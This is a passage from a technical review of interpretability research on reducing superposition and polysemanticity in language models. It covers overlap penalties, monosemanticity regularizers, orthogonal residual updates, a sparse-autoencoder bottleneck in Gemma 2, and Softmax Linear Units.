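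If features share neurons by an accident of training, a change to training could separate them without a new architecture. Lecomte and colleagues propose duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. The researchers did not test this idea.

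### Which sharing lowers the loss

The toy results suggest that overlap is harder to remove from the residual stream than from the neurons. When a vector has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, overlap lowers the loss, and the only way to remove it at that width is to represent fewer features. If there are fewer neurons than features, some sharing is useful, though in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues much of it could be removed with little or no increase in loss. If there are enough neurons for every feature, sharing is mostly an accident of the starting weights and the learning rate.

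Large language models probably have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Adler and Shavit cite the roughly twelve million interpretable features that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The same researchers thought the true number was likely orders of magnitude higher. No ordinary MLP layer has close to that many neurons. Some polysemanticity is therefore probably useful, but chance may still determine which features share a neuron, and there may be more sharing than the loss requires. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much a shortage of neurons and chance each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

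More toy models are unlikely to show how much overlap is useful, because their results depend on the number of features, how often they occur together, and how heavily the loss penalizes large errors, all of which the experimenter chooses. A more direct test is to train two transformers of the same size, discourage overlap in one, and compare their losses. If the losses are the same and the model with less overlap has not dropped any features, the overlap that was removed was not useful.

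## Training penalties on overlap and correlation between features

The most direct way to discourage overlap is to charge for it during training, by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, for example the error in predicting the next token. *R* measures overlap, and λ sets how much task performance to give up for less overlap. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model, so researchers can easily train a series of models that differ only in λ.

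Researchers have computed *R* from weights, activations and dictionary directions. For weights, it is usually the sum of squared dot products between weight vectors, $\sum_{i<j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. For activations, it is the distance between their correlation matrix and the identity matrix, which is zero when no two activations are correlated. For a dictionary, the formula is the same as for weights, but the vectors are the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder learned.

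The effect of an overlap penalty depends less on its formula than on which vectors it compares. In the toy network of Elhage et al. (2022), each column of *W* was the direction of a known feature, so penalizing overlap between columns would have penalized overlap between features. A transformer's weight vectors don't come matched to known features. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, each of which copies one of two input coordinates. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, so the penalty is zero even if the input holds three overlapping features whose directions are 120 degrees apart.

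Activations are no better a guide. If those three features are independent and vary equally, the covariance matrix of the two coordinates is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i w_i^{\top} = \tfrac{3}{2}\, I.$$

The coordinates are therefore uncorrelated, and after rescaling the activation penalty is also zero. The same is true for any number of such features, provided their root-mean-square overlap equals the Welch bound. The penalty can also be positive when there is no interference. If "Christmas" and "December" each had their own neuron, the features would not interfere, but the neurons would be correlated because the features tend to occur together.

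### Inhibiting or encouraging monosemantic neurons

Two groups tried to make neurons more or less monosemantic by acting on their activations, and they wanted opposite things. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed to inhibit monosemantic neurons. They had switched off a neuron for French text in Pythia models of several sizes, and the loss on French rose a good deal in the model with 70 million parameters and much less in the one with 6.9 billion. They inferred that large models depend less on monosemantic neurons and that this helps to explain why large models perform better. (A large model might also have several neurons for French, all of them monosemantic, and hardly miss one.)

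To pick out monosemantic neurons during training, they gave each activation *z* the score

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar{z})^2}{S^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average activation and $S^2$ its variance. A high score means that the neuron is far from its usual value, which is weak evidence of a single meaning. A neuron that fires rarely, but for both French text and chess moves, can score as high as one that fires only for French.

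Replacing a high-scoring activation with its average does not alone inhibit the neuron. Depending on the implementation, either no gradient reaches the neuron or training makes it fire harder to restore the missing signal. Wang and colleagues therefore passed the average to the later layers and reversed the sign of the gradient, so steps that would have strengthened the neuron weakened it. The gains were small. With tuned settings, the average score of BERT, an early language model, on the GLUE language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.5. The largest of three image classifiers improved from 85.1% to 85.2% on ImageNet.

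The sign reversal assumes that a neuron's activation is already useful, which is doubtful early in training. In their follow-up on pretraining, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) instead used the logarithm of $(z-\bar z)^2$ as a penalty on the 2% of activations with the highest scores in two middle layers. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Average accuracy on three sets of questions rose by roughly one percentage point (about 2% in relative terms), and the largest model took 1.5% longer per step. Dropout, which switches off activations at random, did as well as the penalty on the 410-million-parameter model when the prompt contained no worked examples.

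Wang and colleagues applied this penalty to the output of transformer blocks, which is the residual stream. There is little reason to expect features to line up with coordinates there, so it is unclear what the penalty inhibited.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the premise of the 2023 proposal. Using a different measure, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weights, they found no steady relation between monosemanticity and size. Pythia 410M came out as more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B came out as less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. They argued for encouraging monosemanticity and did so with the activation penalty

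$$R = \lVert zz^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2,$$

where *z* now stands for the normalised activations of one MLP layer and the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. They added it, with a weight of 0.0001, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

On the base version of Llama 2 7B, adding the penalty to DPO raised the share of answers to toxic prompts that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable from 44% to 56%. The share rose from 45.6% to 53.3% on a test of reframing negative thoughts, and from 11.1% to 22.2% on a test of sycophancy. Llama 3 8B improved by an average of 3.8 percentage points over the three tests. The results depended heavily on which layer the penalty applied to, and the best layer differed from test to test.

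Yan and colleagues used decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity and checked it by comparing the activations that different texts produce. Activations became less similar between texts, but this doesn't show that features became less correlated with each other. The team also listed the tokens most closely associated with the strongest MLP dimensions, but gave no such list for a model trained with plain DPO. They explain the better answers by saying that DPO overfits when preference data is scarce and the penalty slows this down. Slower overfitting would improve answers whether or not any features became easier to separate.

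One group penalised activations that stand out and the other those that resemble one another, and both reported better models. These results do not contradict each other, because neither group measured the overlap between features. Both penalties may simply have worked as general regularisers, like dropout.

### Orthogonal residual updates

A layer can also be made to write at right angles to what the residual stream already contains. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, did this through the architecture, with no penalty. If *x* is the current stream vector and *f* is the update that an attention or MLP module has computed, they remove the part of *f* that lies along *x* and add the rest:

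$$x_{\text{new}} = x + f - \frac{x \cdot f}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x.$$

The actual version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The reasoning is that the removed part only rescales what is already there, which is a poor use of a computationally heavy module. The extra arithmetic is less than 0.1% of an MLP layer's computation at a width of 768.

Among image classifiers trained from scratch, a ViT-B vision transformer reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the change, compared with 71.1% with ordinary updates. Gains for ResNets, an older kind of image network, were much smaller and sometimes absent. Oh and colleagues did not test language models. They tracked the length of the stream vector and its angle to each module's output, neither of which measures feature interference.

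There is also no reason to expect interference to fall. The update is orthogonal to the stream vector, which is a sum of many features, and not to the individual features. Suppose the stream holds features A and B along (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at strength 1, so that *x* = (1, 1). A module can add a new feature along (1, −1)/√2, which is orthogonal to *x* but has dot products of 0.71 and −0.71 with A and B. The rule can also create side effects. If a module writes (1, 0) to strengthen A, the projection turns this into (0.5, −0.5), which strengthens A by half as much as intended and weakens B by the same amount.

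### Nearly orthogonal directions in Gemma 2

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, dealt with the problem of unknown features by making a dictionary part of the model. They started from Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and an existing sparse autoencoder with 65,536 dictionary directions. For each activation vector *x*, the autoencoder computes a strength for every direction, keeps the 20 largest and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of those 20 directions, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant vector.

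The first step was to fine-tune the autoencoder on the loss

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error and the second penalises overlap between directions. A dictionary of this size has over two billion pairs of directions, too many to compute at every step. Miller and colleagues drew 1,024 directions at random each time and penalised only the overlaps among them, so any given pair came up about once in 4,100 steps.

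The second step was to freeze the directions and insert the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers. The later layers then receive $\hat x$ in place of *x*, so the first half of the model can pass information to the second only through at most 20 dictionary directions per token. The dictionary directions are therefore the model's features at this point by construction, which makes the penalty more meaningful here than a penalty on neurons.

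To adjust the rest of the model to the new bottleneck, Miller and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices. They adapted the attention matrices and the unfrozen parts of the autoencoder. Both steps used one pass through MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and together took about 24 hours on four GPUs. They produced four models, with λ equal to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

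### A bound on side effects

Miller and colleagues also proved a theorem about why lower overlap should make interventions cleaner. Let *Z* be the list of true feature strengths. The model stores them as a sum of directions and reads them back with dot products, so it recovers *GZ*, where *G* is the Gram matrix. Suppose that the correct output depends on *AZ* for some matrix *A*, and the model's output depends on *AGZ* in the same way. Now raise feature *j* by an amount δ. The inputs to the two output distributions differ by

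$$A(G - I)(Z + \delta e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is a list with a one in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. If all directions are orthogonal, *G* equals *I* and the difference vanishes. Otherwise, the overlaps in column *j* of *G* − *I* determine how far the intervention spills over.

The softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, changes by at most half as much as its input. Combining this with the expression above, and averaging over the choice of *j*, gives

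$$\text{average squared error} \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A \rVert^2\,(N-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2).$$

*N* is the number of features and μ is the mean squared overlap between pairs. Miller and colleagues call μ the self-coherence, though coherence usually means the largest overlap. *K* features are active at random, with strengths that have mean zero and variance σ², and ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which *A* can stretch a vector. The error bound is proportional to μ, which the penalty reduces.

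The theorem describes a simpler model than the one in the experiment, where a trained encoder chooses the 20 strongest features and the later layers are nonlinear. The theorem's bound is also very loose. In an artificial example with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that less overlap reduced the error, but the error stayed well below the bound.

### Swapping one name for another

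Overlap between the directions fell steadily as λ rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard test of school-level word problems, did not differ significantly between the four models. It was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% that other researchers had reported for 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on the same data. Because all four models contain the autoencoder, comparing them shows the penalty's effect on accuracy but not the effect of forcing everything through 20 directions.

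The main test was whether changing a single concept would leave the rest undisturbed. Miller and colleagues found 12 dictionary features that each stood for a man's first name, such as Mike or Jacob, and chose 30 GSM8K problems about a man. Wherever the feature for the original name was active, they set it to zero and added the feature for another name at a fixed strength of 200. Using 12 original names with 11 replacements each on 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. A perfect intervention would change only the name in the solution.

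All four models dropped the old name at least 99% of the time. The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest one. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% across all penalties and insertion strengths. In one informal trial, Miller and colleagues replaced Mike with a feature that normally responds to aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

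More direct measures of side effects changed less. One is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often the model uses each feature before and after the swap and is zero if the frequencies are the same.

| Penalty λ | Tokens kept in order | Divergence in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
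| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did slightly better than none on both measures, although the confidence intervals for the first overlap. The two weaker penalties did worse than none, which suggests that less overlap does not always mean fewer side effects. Results for other concepts were also mixed. The strictest penalty raised the share of tokens kept from 0.761 to 0.819 for animals but barely changed it for places.

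Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, with 14,336 directions and the autoencoder after layer 12 of 16, supported the main finding. Stricter penalties again made the new name more likely to appear, and the two strictest also made the old one more likely to disappear. Accuracy seemed somewhat lower under the stricter penalties, but the difference was not significant with only 180 cases. The penalty did not make features easier to describe. Another language model correctly matched descriptions of Gemma's features to one of five text snippets between 37% and 47% of the time, with no significant difference between penalties.

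There is therefore good evidence that the penalty made it easier to insert a chosen concept, but weaker evidence that it reduced side effects in general. The test was also fairly easy because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a person's name doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. A name could be swapped cleanly even if features that matter to the calculation still interfered with each other. Each model had only one constrained layer and was adapted only to mathematics, and nobody measured whether features overlapped more in the other layers to compensate.

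### How far the overlap can fall

The penalty can't make 65,536 directions orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square overlap between unit vectors is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{65{,}536 - 2{,}304}{2{,}304 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.0205.$$

Sampling hides this limit during training. Any 1,024 directions could be exactly orthogonal, so the penalty could reach zero on one sample, but not on all samples at once. It can still reduce large overlaps and spread the unavoidable remainder evenly over all pairs.

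Even with overlaps of 0.02, the false signals add up. If 20 features of equal strength are active and their overlaps with an inactive feature have random signs, a plain dot product will typically give the inactive feature a reading of √20 × 0.0205, or about 9% of that strength. The limit also weakens the theorem. For this dictionary, (*N* − 1)μ is at least about 27, so with ‖*A*‖ and δ both equal to 1, the bound on the squared error is above 13. The squared distance between two probability distributions is never greater than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

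Removing a third of the 65,536 directions would lower the limit only slightly, from 0.0205 to 0.0203. Even so, the model with the strictest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the model without a penalty. The unused features may have been redundant, or they may have stood for things the model no longer represents. The stable GSM8K score shows only that they were not needed for school mathematics.

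Weight decay removed the rarer features from the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, and other training methods can also reduce superposition by removing features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied adversarial training, which earlier work had found to reduce superposition. In this method, half of the loss comes from inputs altered slightly to cause the largest error. Elimadi trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and made 30 features thirty times as strong as the other 70. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

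The outcome depends heavily on the set-up, because the alterations were a tenth of the average input size, which is several times the full strength of a weak feature. But an overlap penalty could have the same outcome, so a fall in measured overlap needs to be reported with a count of the remaining features and, ideally, a test of how much information the model retains about the rare ones.

### Whether related concepts should overlap

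Penalizing all overlap between features means assuming that none of it is useful. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They studied the token embeddings of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between the two vectors in each pair to get a direction. They then compared these directions with a survey in which people had rated 301 words on the same scales.

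Many pairs of directions were almost orthogonal, but many others had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, far higher than expected for random directions in thousands of dimensions. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind, and the model's directions for softness and kindness overlap. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed this shared structure by whitening, which makes the embedding coordinates uncorrelated, the match between word positions and human ratings became about 20% weaker.

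The same overlaps cause side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one direction and asked the model to judge the word on a different scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. The size of this effect across pairs of scales was proportional to the cosine similarity between their directions. In the smallest model, it reached about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. This is interference to an engineer who wants to adjust only one property, but it may also be a reasonable inference, since a person who came to see winter as more beautiful might well see it as kinder too.

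The largest overlaps between features are the most likely to be meaningful, but a squared penalty pushes hardest against them. It penalizes an overlap of 0.2 a hundred times as much as an overlap of 0.02. The penalty of Miller and colleagues applies the same rule to every pair. Their theorem assumes that the correct response to a change in one feature leaves the others unchanged, so it counts every side effect as an error.

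The objection is limited because whitening altered finished embeddings, and the model had no further training in which to adapt. A model trained under a penalty could keep "soft" and "kind" at right angles and represent their connection by activating both for the same words. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did something similar when they gave correlated features orthogonal directions where space allowed. The drawback is that later layers would have to learn about each feature separately, whereas with overlapping directions some of what they learn about one also applies to the other. Kozlowski and colleagues also looked only at token embeddings, and features in the middle layers may overlap for different reasons. Miller and colleagues' results do not settle the question, because word problems about money and apples hardly depend on whether soft things seem kind. A better test would apply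 the penalty during training on general text and then check whether the model still makes such associations.

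## Softmax linear units: an activation function that makes neurons compete

Instead of adding an overlap penalty to the loss function, one can redesign the MLP layer's activation function so that a feature keeps its strength if it occupies one neuron and loses strength if it occupies many. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to try this in language models. It came from Anthropic shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition* and has many of the same authors. Its experiments used models of up to 50 billion parameters, far larger than those in the penalty experiments. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) made neurons look much easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance, but it probably did so partly by hiding features.

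### A gate that depends on the whole layer

Many transformers of the time used an activation function called GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. For a neuron with input $x_i$ it is close to

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x_i) \approx x_i \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7\,x_i).$$

The sigmoid is a gate that rises from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Each neuron's gate depends only on that neuron's own input, so it makes no difference how many other neurons are active. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

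$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The gates now add up to 1, so one gate can open further only if others close.

Elhage and colleagues give three examples with four neurons. The input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), since the two large values share the gate and the small ones almost vanish. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, with a first entry of 3.79. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The last two inputs differ in length, but (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0) and still shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In general, a feature with equal values on *k* neurons shrinks by a factor of at least *k*. Training can therefore produce a strong signal for later layers more easily with one neuron than with many.

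Small examples make the function look a little better than it is in a real layer, which has thousands of neurons, because a neuron with an input of zero still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of zero, an input of 4 on the remaining neuron opens its gate by less than 2%, and opening it halfway takes an input of about 8. A trained network can avoid this by keeping the inputs of idle neurons well below zero, but the overall size of the output still varies a great deal with the inputs across the whole layer.

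SoLU makes it easier for the network to align features with individual neurons, but it doesn't add neurons. If a layer's useful features outnumber its neurons, the network has to drop some features or represent them as combinations of neurons, which SoLU weakens.

### The LayerNorm repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own made neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that they could recover the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation (LayerNorm) directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. They first added it because they thought the size of the activations might be causing trouble in training. They later came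 to believe that it also allowed superposition to return.

The reason is that LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input. Multiplying a vector *v* by a positive number *c* also multiplies its mean $\bar v$ and its standard deviation *s* by *c*, so, leaving out the learned scale and shift,

$$\mathrm{LN}(cv) = \frac{cv - c\bar v}{cs} = \frac{v - \bar v}{s} = \mathrm{LN}(v).$$

The sum in the SoLU formula, $Z = \sum_j e^{x_j}$, is the same for every neuron. SoLU therefore multiplies the vector with entries $x_i e^{x_i}$ by the single number 1/*Z*, and LayerNorm cancels it:

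$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{Z}\,x\,e^{x}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x}).$$

The shared denominator thus has no effect on the model's output, except for a very slight one caused by the small constant that LayerNorm adds to avoid division by zero. One could train the same model with $x\,e^{x}$ and switch to SoLU afterwards. The denominator only changes the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers examined to judge whether neurons were interpretable.

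An example with four neurons shows what passes through the activation function. Suppose feature A puts a value of 4 on the first neuron, and feature B puts a value of 1 on both the third and the fourth.

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B only | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
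| A and B | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

B appears ten times weaker than A in the activations after SoLU. LayerNorm then gives the vectors for A and B exactly the same length, so B can affect later layers as much as A does. B fades only when A is also active. The difference between B's neurons and the idle second neuron then falls from 2 to 0.03, because $x\,e^{x}$ grows so steeply that the largest input dominates.

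This suggests that the network can have two kinds of features. Features on single neurons dominate whenever they are present, while features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no strong single-neuron feature is active. The network can still benefit from the spread-out features if they rarely occur alongside strong single-neuron ones. The toy networks of 2022 depended on a similar condition.

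Elhage and colleagues saw the recovery as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis, because performance dropped when the architecture discouraged superposition and recovered when it allowed superposition again. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because LayerNorm also corrects the widely varying output size that SoLU produces in a large layer. Multiplying every SoLU output by one fixed factor would correct the average size without selectively amplifying weak, spread-out vectors. If that recovered most of the lost performance, superposition would explain less of the drop.

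### Performance with the extra LayerNorm

The main experiments compared SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with ordinary transformers. The models ranged from 1 to 64 layers (about 10 million to 50 billion parameters), with each size roughly four times as large as the one before. Apart from the activation function and its LayerNorm, the two versions had the same design and training settings, which the researchers had not tuned for SoLU.

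At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. The loss mostly differed by no more than 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. Training slowed by less than 1%. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with no consistent difference on the other tests. Worse factual recall would make sense if the change had caused the models to lose rare features, but one test is weak evidence for that.

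The models were therefore nearly equal in size, loss and training compute, which makes the comparison unusually clean. By these measures, designing for interpretability had almost no drawback. It is still unclear what the model's users gained from it.

### Two minutes per neuron

To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues had some of the paper's authors rate neurons without knowing which model each came from. A rater typically saw 20 passages in which a neuron fired strongly, with stronger firing highlighted in deeper red. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The study covered 60 neurons from each of ten models, with a SoLU model and an ordinary one at each of five sizes.

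SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in the models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The larger model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, which was the researchers' informal impression. Something about very deep models or their training may also weaken SoLU's effect.

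The samples were small, however. The gain across the four smaller sizes is much too large to be chance, but the gap at 64 layers is five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The data can't show whether SoLU still helped at that size, and give only a rough idea of how much its benefit had shrunk.

Part of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm. The team trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU and rated 60 of its neurons. The share that were interpretable was about halfway between the shares for the ordinary model and the SoLU model. With so few neurons, that estimate could be off by more than ten percentage points in either direction, but it suggests that competition between neurons doesn't explain the whole gain.

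The ratings agree with what the researchers found when they explored the models more freely. They had made almost no progress with early MLP layers in ordinary transformers but quickly understood many early neurons in SoLU models. Many of these neurons assembled words from tokens or recognised a token in one language. For example, three separate neurons fired on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fired on it in English. Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, such as one that fired on numbers only when they were counts of people. Late neurons often turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely next, as in "stragglers".

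In the one-layer model, the researchers could check such readings against the weights, because neurons there affect the output directly. One neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. As expected, its output weights made tokens with mixed upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely. This check is stronger evidence than a quick rating because it doesn't depend on which passages are chosen.

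### Features below the strongest activations

The ratings covered only the strongest activations, and SoLU was designed to change how strong and weak activations compare. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fired strongly would usually have one meaning overall. They later added a warning to the paper that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for a design that aims to make strong activations monosemantic. They no longer considered the ratings a good guide for choosing architectures.

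Jermyn and colleagues measured the share of a neuron's total response that comes from its strongest feature, which accounts for weaker responses that the human ratings can miss. Suppose a neuron responds at strength 4 to one feature and at strength 0.2 to each of fifty others. Its score is 4/14, or about 0.29, where 1 would be perfectly monosemantic. A human rater who saw only the strongest examples would probably find one clear meaning and mark the neuron as interpretable. Nobody can calculate this score for a language model, because its features are unknown.

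SoLU may also have improved the ratings by making weak activations harder to see. It shrinks them relative to strong ones, so a rater would see fewer stray highlights even if later layers still used the information in the weak activations. One of the three raters found a much bigger difference than the others, rating about 20% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models. The team had the impression that this rater was less willing to ignore small activations. The rater's result could reflect a real reduction in unrelated responses, or responses that had merely become too faint to see.

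To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues collected examples at all levels of activation and compared them before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples failed to match the apparent meaning after the LayerNorm, particularly at low activation levels. One researcher then examined a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, as would be expected if spread-out features passed through SoLU as small values and regained their size afterwards. But this count covers only one neuron, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm.

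Nanda (2023), a co-author of the SoLU paper, suggested further tests in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems. These included looking for neurons with a low activation before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the output, and for tokens where the MLP layer as a whole has a large effect but no single neuron does. Nanda had already released small SoLU and GELU models in pairs with the same starting weights and order of training data.

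In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried these tests on the one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They removed weakly active neurons after the LayerNorm and measured the change in loss, but found no distinct group with a large effect. They also looked for positions where the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm enlarged activations there no more than elsewhere. They reported no compelling evidence for hidden features and considered the question unresolved.

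This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Bagiński and colleagues warn that they worked quickly and that their code may contain errors. Removing neurons one at a time is also a poor way to find a feature spread thinly over many neurons, because most of the feature remains after each removal. A more direct test would set all the weak activations to zero at once after the LayerNorm and measure how much the loss rises. If the strong, readable activations carried nearly all the useful information, the loss would barely change.

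### When a better score hides more

If the two-tier account is right, SoLU separated some features but made others harder to find than in an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues still considered it an improvement because they understood many more features than before. That judgement is fair for a researcher who wants examples of how a model works, since each clean neuron provides one and the hidden features were already mostly unreadable.

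Hidden features are a bigger problem for an auditor who needs a complete list of features, because a set of easily interpreted neurons can look complete when it isn't. If the less important features are the first to share space, as in the toy networks, the hidden features would tend to be those that do little to reduce the average loss. A dangerous but rarely used feature could easily be among them.

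Other designs can have the same problem as SoLU. An interpretability score covers only some of a network's activations, while training can use all of them to reduce the loss. Researchers who choose designs by such a score and also require equal performance may select ones that move mixed features into activations the score does not cover. With SoLU, these were the weak activations, which the LayerNorm made useful again. Equal loss strengthens the suspicion that the mixed features have only moved, because a network that predicts text as well as before probably still represents most of the features it did before. A score is more convincing if it covers the activations that later layers receive, including the weak ones.

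The experiment also didn't measure overlap between feature directions, either among the neurons or in the residual stream. Neurons became easier to label, but the results don't show whether interference fell.

### Later use of SoLU

Researchers used SoLU for a while in small models, mainly because its neurons were convenient to study. For this reason, *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested its automated method for interpreting neurons on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compared SoLU with ReLU and four other functions.

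Researchers then turned to decoding ordinary models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued against trying to prevent superposition by design, and Nanda noted on the list of open problems that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems mattered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) further weakened the case for a special activation function. It found that the MLP neurons of language models already give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do.

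Barez and colleagues describe SoLU as an earlier attempt whose main limitation is the LayerNorm problem. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the pressure to compress features, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse. A smaller change would be a hard limit on how many neurons can fire. This would set weak activations to exactly zero, where SoLU only shrinks them, so LayerNorm would have no hidden signal to enlarge.

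## Wide layers in which only a few neurons fire

A hard limit on the number of active neurons blocks weak signals, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Anthropic researchers tried the tightest possible limit, one active neuron at a time, and still could not interpret the neurons cleanly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave up on language models without superposition because neurons could remain polysemantic even after superposition was gone. They had also expected such models to predict text badly, but they could have accepted that in a research tool.

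### Why a lone neuron can have two meanings

Their explanation uses a model with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, but in the other three quarters of cases it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, so the cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to split its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, which is lower. A yes-or-no signal carries the most information when both answers are equally likely, so training favours a neuron that fires on two features.

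Bricken and colleagues add that squared error may not have this effect. In their example, it comes out the same either way:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Language models train on cross-entropy, so the researchers concluded that no change of architecture would make one fully monosemantic.

However, the incentive to mix features depends on a shortage of neurons, and the example has only one neuron for four features. With 1,000 equally common features, again one per input, and 900 neurons of which exactly one fires, the loss is lowest, at 0.14, when 800 neurons represent one feature each and the other 100 represent two each. If 899 neurons represent one feature each and the last represents the remaining 101, the loss is 0.47. Some mixing therefore lowers the loss, but eight in nine neurons are monosemantic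 in the best arrangement, and with 1,000 neurons there would be no reason to mix features. If some features are rarer than others, merging two rare ones raises the loss least, so a moderate shortage of neurons would mostly affect rare features.

### The TopK rule

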